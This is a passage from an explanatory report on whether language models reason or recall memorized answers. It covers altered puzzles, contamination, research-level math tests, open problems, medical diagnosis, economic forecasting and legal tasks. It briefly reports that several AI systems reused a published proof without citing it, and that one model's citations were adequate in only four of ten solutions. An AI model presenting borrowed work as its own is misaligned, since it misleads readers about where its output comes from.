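These percentages are relative to each model's starting score. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the scores themselves. On the English version of MMLU, the reasoning model o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, a relative loss of 27%. GPT-4o, which has no extended thinking, fell from 84% to 58%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%. GPT-3.5 fell to 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which means it was avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest it did so because "none of the others" is seldom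 the correct choice in the tests that models see during training.

The researchers ran the same experiment on 950 university entrance questions that had never been published. The average loss was 50% on those questions and 57% on MMLU. If the models had mainly been recalling answers to specific test questions, they should have lost far less on the unpublished set. Contamination may account for the difference between the two figures, but most of the loss must have some other cause.

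The replacement also doesn't prevent recall of facts. A model that recalls that the capital is Canberra can choose "None of the other answers" without further analysis when Canberra isn't listed. But it can't rely on a loose association between the question and one of the options. The method is therefore a useful test of whether a model checks an option before choosing it, though that isn't the same as testing whether it reasons.

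Accuracy could also fall because the altered questions give models fewer clues. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models on 15 sets of questions, with and without answer options, and includes versions in which "none of the above" sometimes replaces the right answer. Large models did much better when they reasoned after seeing the options than when they had to answer without them, because the options gave them clues. Removing the correct option takes away some of those clues, so a model could lose accuracy even if it had never seen the question before. This also makes it harder to interpret the results of studies that made the same replacement in medical exam questions.

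### Whether the altered problems are fair

The altered problems may be harder than the originals, or may have more than one reasonable answer. The studies dealt with these objections in different ways.

| Study | Difficulty of the altered version | Precaution against ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Fascendini and colleagues | Easier for people | Accepted other answers if they were logically valid |
| Malek and colleagues | Easier by design | Annotators settled unclear cases together |
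| Yan and colleagues | Still elementary, but needs a new method | Moderators checked every pair |
| Huang and colleagues, simple set | Solvable by the same method | A second annotator checked every answer |
| Huang and colleagues, hard set | Harder by design | A second annotator checked every answer |
| Nezhurina and colleagues | The same, since only small numbers change | Added a clarifying sentence to the version about friends |
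| Sánchez Salido and colleagues | Possibly harder, since every option may need checking | Removed questions that didn't suit the method |

The first objection is serious for the hard set in MATH-Perturb but weak against the riddles and the easier puzzles, where a solver with no memory of the original should have done better on the altered version.

Ambiguity is harder to eliminate, because removing the trick from a riddle can leave an odd question. A listener may reasonably suspect a trick when told that six eggs minus five leaves one and then asked, "How is it possible?" Fascendini and colleagues originally planned to accept one answer per question, but changed their scoring after finding that some questions had other valid answers. The models did much worse on the twins under both scoring rules. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic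 puzzles, and whenever a model gave an unintended but logical answer, they reworded the puzzle to exclude it. The eleven models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variants. Prompts that told the models to think in a structured way improved the results but didn't close the gap.

The typing-error objection is different, because people who raise it accept that the model recognized the original. If someone asks when two cars driving in opposite directions will meet, they probably meant "towards each other", and a helpful assistant might answer the question it thinks they intended. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were correct and to follow the literal wording. The average loss shrank only from 52 points to 47. The instruction helped some models much more than others, and o1's score on the altered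 problems rose from 30% to 41%.

This is reasonable evidence that most of the errors weren't deliberate corrections, but the instruction itself may have caused some of the errors that remained. The right response to 32 of the 158 altered problems is that there is no solution, and telling a model that the problem is correct could imply that one exists.

Rewording the altered problem also doesn't show whether a model recalled the old answer or treated the change as a typing error. Turning the chameleons into football fans makes both less likely, because the model no longer recognizes the original problem. Its written reasoning can sometimes help. If the reasoning includes a statement that the question differs from the usual one and identifies which version is being answered, the model has at least detected the altered detail. If the reasoning restores the old detail without comment, as Claude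 3.5 Sonnet's did with the speakers at the round table, recall is the more likely explanation.

### Results for the newest models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of close variants. It covers 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Gemini 4. Its 544 questions, most of which include an image, are simple for people. They are grouped into 136 families of four that share the same logic but differ in names, numbers or layout. The researchers ran every question six times and estimated from the results how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

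GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and got all 16 answers right for 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%. Part of the gap between each model's two scores arises because even rare mistakes add up over 16 answers. Most of the mistakes also had nothing to do with recall, since 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in reading images, such as miscounting objects.

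A model that graded the mistakes attributed about 8% of them, or less than 1% of all answers, to solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. This shows that such errors still occurred in late 2026. The researchers wrote new questions for this test, and most have no famous original, so the figure doesn't measure how often current models fail on altered versions of well-known puzzles.

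More thinking generally made the models more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right for 35% of families at low effort and 68% at maximum effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 8% with no thinking to 45% at high effort. The gains were mostly on text and symbols. For Gemini 4 Carbon, going from low to high effort raised the result from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Some models gained nothing. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting. Thinking can prevent careless slips as well as recalled answers, so we can't tell from these gains how much the models relied on recall to begin with.

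Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The questions are therefore not a random sample of easy tasks, and they probably make the models look less reliable than they are in everyday use.

Recent studies therefore provide little evidence on how thinking affects models' answers to altered classics. Fascendini and colleagues tested 2026 models on such problems, but without thinking. Kelly and colleagues varied the thinking but mostly used questions without a famous original. The published RoR-Bench and MATH-Perturb results cover models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a weak guide to the systems now in use.

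Running the old tests again on new models would only partly fill the gap, because altered problems can end up in the training data once they are published. Nezhurina and colleagues released their question about Alice's brother in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, answered it almost perfectly but performed poorly on a similar, unreleased question about both Alice and Bob. Contamination is a guess here, since the two releases were only a month apart, but the researchers showed that it could produce the same pattern. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original question. Its accuracy on that question rose from almost zero to nearly 100% for most sets of numbers, but it still failed on the version with Alice and Bob.

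## Performance on problems with no published answer

A model can't recall an answer that didn't exist when its developers trained it. If it solves such a problem, it guessed, worked the answer out, or applied a method it already knew. A correct guess is unlikely even on the AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and practically impossible when the task is to write a proof. A familiar method is a more plausible explanation than guessing, because most new problems resemble older ones.

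How much a model can rely on familiar methods depends on the kind of problem. Contest organisers write new questions every year, but the questions must be solvable by strong school students in a few hours with standard techniques. If a mathematician has solved a research problem but hasn't published the solution, the answer isn't online, although a proof of a similar result may be. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, and experts have usually tried the obvious methods already. Open problems are therefore the hardest to solve from memory, but they also produce the least controlled evidence. In a contest, every model gets the same questions and marking scheme, while solutions to open problems tend to appear one at a time, after an unknown number of failures and often with human help.

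Success on new problems also doesn't show what a model does when it could recall the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 solved most of Greenblatt's competition problems, but it seems to have recalled its answer to the AIME divisor problem.

### New contest and coding questions

The usual test compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that works out its answers should score about the same on both, while a model that recalls them should score lower on the later set.

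In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) used a looser version of this design. They gave GPT-4o 1,191 programming questions from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. GPT-4o solved 77% of the easy questions, 64% of the medium ones and 48% of the hard ones. LeetCode numbers its questions in the order it adds them, and on the medium and hard ones GPT-4o did worse the newer the question was. The researchers concluded that it was relying on memory.

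That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Recall could produce this trend because older questions have had more time to collect published solutions. But a gradual rise in difficulty within LeetCode's three broad levels could produce it too. Testing two models with different cutoffs on the same questions would help separate the explanations. If the questions had become harder, both models should start to do worse on questions released around the same date, whereas recall should make each model's accuracy fall after its own cutoff.

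Jo and colleagues also took 750 questions that GPT-4o had solved and replaced one keyword in each with a synonym. The model solved 93% of the reworded questions, and about 91% when they replaced three keywords. The original score was 100% only because the researchers had chosen questions the model solved, so a model whose answers vary between runs would have failed some on a second attempt even with the same wording. The researchers tested no reasoning models because they expected written steps to matter little for such questions.

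The International Mathematical Olympiad is a harder test, with new problems every year that require full proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models have reached gold-medal standard on it. Recalling stored answers can't explain that result, but training on decades of past papers might explain part of it, as practice does for human contestants.

Contest problems also don't stay new to models for long. The divisor problem was new in 2025, but the training data of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, already included leaked AIME solutions. A score on a "new" contest therefore means little unless we know when the model's training data ends.

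### Research problems with unpublished solutions

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, each of which they had already answered with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted the answers encrypted and released them about a week later. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain that AI systems have become so good at searching the literature and translating questions from one form to another that it is hard to tell whether they solved a problem or found an existing solution. Using questions that had never appeared online or in a talk would at least prevent a system from looking up the answer directly.

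Anyone could take part in this first round, and the organisers didn't grade the results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts by an internal model on all ten problems, with people choosing the best of several tries. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that all the models combined had solved "maybe eight" and had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Because the round didn't limit attempts or human help, it shows only that the output included correct proofs.

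*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls for the second round, which the organisers ran themselves. Contributors could not discuss their problems with an AI system unless its provider retained none of the data. The organisers then tried the candidate problems on several leading models and discarded two whose answers followed quickly from existing papers. None of these models solved any of the final ten within 30 minutes. The test covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. Each system had 24 hours and no human assistance. At least two specialists graded each solution without knowing which system had produced it. Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one of the four systems.

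One of the seven shows particularly well how a model can use a published method. Giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends makes a Möbius band, but this is impossible if the strip is too short for its width. In 2025, Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof of a 1977 conjecture that the length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times the width. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a surface of triangles that stretch along some edges and shrink along others, so his theorem no longer applied. A solver would have to find a new proof or realise that his 2025 paper was relevant and adapt its argument. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

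Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two of them even kept his labels B, T, D and H, and neither cited his paper. The fourth system, Princeton's Momus, applied his theorem as though it covered the new surfaces, and the referees rejected its solution. (A technical fault had also disrupted some of Momus's runs.)

The copied labels are strong evidence that these systems drew on one particular paper. But only Momus's attempt was template recall in the sense used here, because it applied a familiar result without checking that it fitted. The other three had to adapt the argument to triangles that change shape, which takes some reasoning, though much less than devising the argument. They also had limited access to papers online during the test, so they may have read Schwartz's proof then rather than recalled it from training.

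Other solutions relied less on published work. One problem involved biased coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. The task was to find the values of p for which the coins landing heads have a total weight of at least p, with probability at least p. The mathematicians who set the problem had answered part of it by linking it to a decades-old conjecture on which someone else had made progress. The ProofCouncil system, from a team led by researchers at ETH Zurich, missed that link and settled a different set of values, partly with an argument the referees considered new, so its solution depended less on knowing the literature than the human one did. Another problem, about an equation with random noise, had taken its contributors four to five weeks. One system found a correct proof using a different method that impressed the referees.

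Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems did best when a problem resembled published results. 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, reports that Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said the unsolved problems weren't necessarily harder and might instead be further from the existing literature. A model that depended on familiar methods would show this pattern, but so would a human mathematician, and ten problems are too few to measure the strength of the effect.

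The third round, in October 2026, used ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Each solution received a score between −1 and 1, so a wrong answer scored lower than no answer, and the organisers counted 0.5 or more as correct. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the scores and how many systems could search the web.

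| System | Main models | Web search | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | On | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | On | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | On | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | Off | 3 (declined to answer 5) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | Off | 0 |

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, and every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. The three systems with web search did best, but search alone can't explain the ranking, since MerLean also had it and solved only four. These results rule out a stored answer to the exact question in nearly every case. It is harder to tell how much the systems relied on borrowed methods, because they often failed to credit what they used. First Proof (2026) reports that referees found the citations adequate in only four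 of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. A specialist may recognise an uncredited argument, as Schwartz's referees did, but a general reader would probably take it for the model's own.

### Open problems

Mathematicians call a problem open when they don't know of a solution, but one may already have been published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, replied that the solutions were in published papers he hadn't been aware of. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search but hadn't solved the problems itself.

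Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, discuss a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao describes a range of ways a model can reach a solution. At one end, the model reproduces a full solution that is already in the literature. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in a way that can count as genuine research. Adamczewski and Bloom add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls in this range. Three famous results from 2026 are clearly not reproductions of published solutions, since specialists had worked on these problems for decades without finding an answer.

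In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture held that, for a set of points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model solved the problem in one shot. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI indicated that the model did not use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If so, the model wrote out the argument without a program to reject false steps. "We are in wondrous times," said even Kambhampati, who thinks that reasoning models mostly do approximate retrieval, in response to the result.

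In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that if polynomial formulas move the points in space in a way that stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then other polynomial formulas can undo the move. Alpöge posted explicit formulas in three dimensions for which this fails. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that a colleague, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem and that several mathematicians independently verified the result.

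A counterexample like this is unusually clean evidence because a reader can verify it without trusting the model's account of how it got there. The reader can check the stretching factor by calculation, then look for two points that the formulas send to the same place. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. It therefore probably wasn't found by blind trial and error, but the example alone doesn't show how much of the idea came from Alpöge and how much from the model.

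The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain points where a formula called the zeta function equals zero all lie on the line where a coordinate called the real part is 1/2. The positions of these points determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In August, an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a related question about the zeta function. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

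In October, an OpenAI model proved that none of the points has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, were less sure how original the method was. The proof's paper contains a new sieve, a technique for filtering numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari was surprised by the theorem itself, because nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis.

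Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann Hypothesis and a more general version in November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the result as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper for people to read. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had certified it.

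The work took months of repeated attempts. Alpöge steered it towards a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, and Claude supplied steps near the end that Alpöge had not foreseen. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That sounds like recombination on an enormous scale. Recombination is still reasoning if the pieces have to fit this problem, and they do fit in a proof that Lean accepts. It will be easier to judge how much of the method is new once mathematicians have extracted an argument they can follow. Because an expert guided the work, the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

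### How often the models fail

Famous successes are weak evidence of how often a model can solve a problem it hasn't seen, because companies seldom publish the failures. OpenAI's October release is a partial exception. Leech and colleagues report that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372, or 9%. The model solved 63% of those in full and special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of all the problems it attempted. The average result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, although the theorem about the zeta function came from a different procedure. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so it is hard to tell how much their wording helped.

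Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on a set of problems fixed in advance. Bloom selected 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still listed as open, favouring interesting and difficult ones. Each system had $300 to spend per problem and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their design doesn't deal with contamination, since someone may have published a solution that Bloom doesn't know about. Low scores also aren't evidence of recall, because a model that reasons well can still fail on problems that specialists have failed to solve for decades, particularly on a limited budget.

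Models rarely solve problems chosen for their difficulty, but they seem to succeed often when only the solved problems are announced. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) proposes sampling conjectures at random from recent papers, which would better show how models do on the ordinary questions mathematicians ask.

### Inventing a method

A model can solve a mathematical problem by borrowing any method that works. A more direct test of invention would give the model a goal that people have only recently reached, such as a better way of training AI systems, and compare its method with theirs. The model must not have seen the human method, or it could score well by recalling it. Newer models may train on that method once researchers publish it, so each generation of models would need a new test.

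## Tests on medical, economic, legal and open-ended analysis

A computer can check a proof, but a person usually has to judge a diagnosis, a legal opinion or an essay, and such answers are often partly right. For example, one doctor might write "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's inner lining, and another might write "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus". The second is more specific, but both could lead to the same treatment.

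Recall is harder to detect in medical, economic, legal and open-ended analysis than in altered maths problems, where the familiar answer is wrong and therefore easy to spot. A familiar analysis of a patient or a company is seldom entirely wrong, because standard methods work in most cases. A reader who doesn't know the case well may mistake a competent but generic analysis for one based on the facts.

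Famous cases are another problem, because the model may know how they ended. The web has many accounts of the 2008 financial crisis, so a model that assesses a bank as it looked in 2007 may point to weaknesses that few analysts noticed at the time.

### Medical exams and diagnoses

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided the grading problem by using multiple-choice questions. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was the right choice, and 68 questions passed. Some of the other 32 may have failed because exam questions often ask for the best next step, and if that step isn't listed, the second-best can be a reasonable answer.

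The researchers asked six models to reason step by step through both versions of the 68 questions. The article's text and table give different figures for the drops in accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The figures below are from the text. A press summary, Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, also gives 18 for ChatGPT.

| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered | Lost | Drop in percentage points |
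|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 42 | 18 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 40 | 23 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 33 | 25 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 | 38 |

Scores fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should keep its score, because the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions. That standard is too strict, because the altered questions may be harder. Doctors might also do worse on them, but the study didn't test any. It also didn't include a version in which "None of the other answers" replaced a wrong option, which would have shown how much the phrase alone lowers scores.

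Even so, Llama's fall from 55 correct answers to 29 is hard to explain if the model works out the answer first and then looks for it in the list. DeepSeek R1's drop of six correct answers is much weaker evidence. The test had only 68 questions, so R1's true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 percentage points.

Microsoft's study of stepwise diagnosis does not provide a list of possible diagnoses to choose from. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied the study's publication in *Science* in October, the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

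*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in an earlier version of the study. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full published case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If someone orders a test that the original article doesn't mention, this model makes up a realistic result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model scores the diagnosis from one to five. A score of four or more counts as correct, which roughly means that the patient would have received the right treatment.

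MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors who debate what to do next. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could rule it out. These instructions make template recall less likely because they require the model to check whether the obvious diagnosis fits. But the model could still start with a diagnosis it remembers from the published case and order the tests that confirm it.

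Nori and colleagues used 304 cases that appeared in the journal between 2017 and 2025, and kept the newest 56, from 2024 and 2025, out of the system's development. They chose the newest partly to check for memorization, since many of these cases came out after the models' training cutoffs. Others may have come out earlier, so a high score on the 56 could still include some remembered diagnoses. To rule that out, a researcher would have to compare each model's accuracy on cases from before and after its own cutoff.

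The openings are often specific enough for a model to recognise. A case from May 2025 begins with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. A model that later trained on the article might remember the diagnosis from those details. One version of MAI-DxO has to diagnose from the opening alone. Nori and colleagues included it as the cheapest option, but it could also be used to test for recall. If a model often diagnosed old cases correctly from the opening but failed on equally hard new ones, it would probably be remembering the old ones.

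Unpublished patient records avoid this problem. In an April 2026 paper in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on classic training cases and on the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, as M3 Global Research reports. The model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Its lead was largest when the least information was available, such as when a patient had just arrived.

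Since the charts were private, the model can't have recalled these patients' diagnoses. It may have matched their symptoms to typical patterns of disease, but doctors do that too, and at an early stage they have little other information. The test used only text, so it left out whatever a doctor learns from looking at the patient.

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* warns that a model may reach the right diagnosis from stored knowledge without considering the alternatives. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham found results consistent with this when they tested 21 models in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the models named the right disease at the end over 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possible diseases earlier.

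*LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* notes that the 29 cases came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference that anyone can read online. The models may well have trained on some of them. But a solver who had never seen the cases would also do better at the end, once the test results were in. A model also has more ways to be wrong when it lists possible diseases than when it names just one.

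### Economic forecasts

Forecasts are easier to grade than diagnoses because the official figure eventually comes out. To test a model on many forecasts at once, researchers often ask it to predict what happened in past years, but those answers are in its training data.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for economic figures by name and date. For some dates before its October 2023 training cutoff, it gave the exact closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It also gave unemployment rates accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers found no such recall for dates after the cutoff.

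Telling GPT-4o to ignore what it knew made no difference to its accuracy. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed it to disregard everything after 2010 and predict whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. Growth did so in about half of all quarters, so guessing would score about 50%. The model scored 97.6% on quarters before the 2010 cutoff and 98.0% on quarters between that cutoff and the end of its training data. On quarters after its training data ended, it scored 40%.

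Fewer than ten quarters had passed between that cutoff and the latest version of the paper, so the 40% is a poor measure of how well GPT-4o can forecast. But a forecaster with a true accuracy of 98% would almost never get more than half of even a few quarters wrong, so most of the earlier success must have come from memory.

Hiding names didn't reliably prevent recall either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from the transcript of an earnings call with investors held by the furniture company Ethan Allen. GPT-4o still identified the company and the first quarter of 2018 from the remaining text, which mentioned production delays, a large order of new products and a change in tax law. It also named the company correctly in every disguised call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it gave the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time.

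Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove more generally that past data can't settle whether a model is forecasting or remembering. A researcher wants to know what the model would forecast if the same training had used only data up to a given date, but can observe only the model trained on all the data. If the outcome was in the training data, a correct forecast could come from skill or memory. A wrong forecast is no more informative, because the model may remember the outcome but answer as someone who didn't know it would.

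The same difficulty affects judgements that don't look like forecasts. Suppose a researcher asks whether a 2007 article about the housing market is optimistic or negative. A model trained only on earlier text might call it optimistic, while one also trained on accounts of the crash might call it negative. The second model hasn't recalled an answer, since people may never have classified the article. But its judgement depends on information that a reader in 2007 didn't have, and its written explanation might never mention that information.

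*Large Language Models (2024)*, which sets out rules for using these models in economics, is more optimistic. It argues that economists can manage training data leakage by choosing the model and research design carefully. Their conclusions then depend on some guarantee about what the model was trained on. The two positions are similar in practice, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues also accept models trained only on text up to a known date, and tests on data from after a model's training cutoff.

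*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's accuracy depends on recall. Its measure of recall falls to about zero for events after the training cutoff, as it should if it detects memory rather than how easy the questions are. A simpler safeguard is to ask before anyone knows the answer. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) has models estimate economic figures before their official release, so they can't have memorized the answers. A model could still use a memorized rule of thumb, such as repeating the last unemployment figure, which is usually close because unemployment changes little from month to month. Its accuracy is evidence of analysis only if it beats that simple forecast.

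GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, but the argument applies equally to models that are, because extended thinking doesn't remove anything from a model's parameters.

### Legal work

Law is a promising field in which to look for template recall, because laws change while old commentary stays online. In *Chevron* (1984), the US Supreme Court told judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court overruled that decision in June 2024, but forty years of textbooks and judgments apply it. If a researcher states in the question that *Chevron* no longer holds, and the model's answer still relies on it to defer to the agency, that would be template recall. Without that statement, the same answer might only mean that the model's knowledge is out of date.

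Changing the facts of a case can serve the same purpose. If a researcher moves the date of an accident so that the victim sues too late, a model that reasons about the case should notice that the claim now fails, while one that follows the usual template might discuss negligence and never mention the deadline.

*“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) cites Harvey LAB, a set of realistic legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the tasks in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. As with other general legal benchmarks, these results don't show whether GPT-6.2's successful answers followed familiar templates, or whether its failures came from templates that didn't fit.

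### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could use concepts they could define. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, though it recognised the error when asked.

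The researchers explain why this is a problem for exams. A person who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few questions expose the mistake. The researchers call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Formally, an interpretation f labels every possible definition or example of a concept as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f* on S but not everywhere else. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly hid the absence of real villages.

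In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise examples of the concepts, write their own examples and edit others. Some of the literary examples were poems from competitions held after the models' training cutoffs, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples.

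Among concepts that the models had defined correctly, the reported failure rate was 55% for recognising examples and 40% each for writing and editing. The 55% can't be compared directly with the other figures because it is double the actual error rate of about 27%. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing equal 100%. A forum post, *Let’s look at another “LLMs lack true understanding” paper*, objects that this doubling inflates the numbers and that people also have gaps between what they can define and what they can use. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't run the test on people.

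Extended thinking didn't solve the problem. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the main experiment, was slightly better than average at recognising and writing examples, but failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

R1 did much better on a consistency test, which asked each model for an example or non-example of a concept and later asked it to classify its own answer. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, R1 about 2% and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. Reasoning training may have helped, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, a conventional model, was more consistent than the reasoning model o1-mini.

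Another experiment began with questions from MMLU. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and then grade its own answers in separate conversations. Claude, for instance, correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where the father's grandfather of one was the brother of the mother's grandfather of the other. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when grading it. Across all the models, the grades contradicted the answers in about 31% of cases (the paper doubles this rate). Such a contradiction shows that a model applies a concept unreliably, but not whether the answer or the grading is at fault.

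These results are consistent with a model having memorized definitions without a reliable procedure for applying them. Definitions appear all over the web in similar wording, but a new poem has to be checked line by line. However, remembering a definition is legitimate, and a model can misapply one for reasons unrelated to recall. For example, rhyme depends on sound, and a language model works with pieces of written words. The experiment is better evidence that a correct textbook explanation doesn't guarantee sound analysis. Adding several application questions to the keystone only slightly improved predictions of whether a model would get ten more right.

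Nearly identical answers from several models to an open question are only weak evidence of recall. Developers train their models on overlapping text and often reward the same style, so two models may choose the same points without reproducing any particular document. If the question has a clearly best answer, careful analysts should also agree on it. An unusual detail shared with one source is stronger evidence, like the labels that AI systems copied from Schwartz's proof in the First Proof test. A researcher can also change the facts of the question. If the models' essays barely change and still agree with one another, they probably follow a template that doesn't depend on those facts.

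### Progress on verifiable and open-ended tasks

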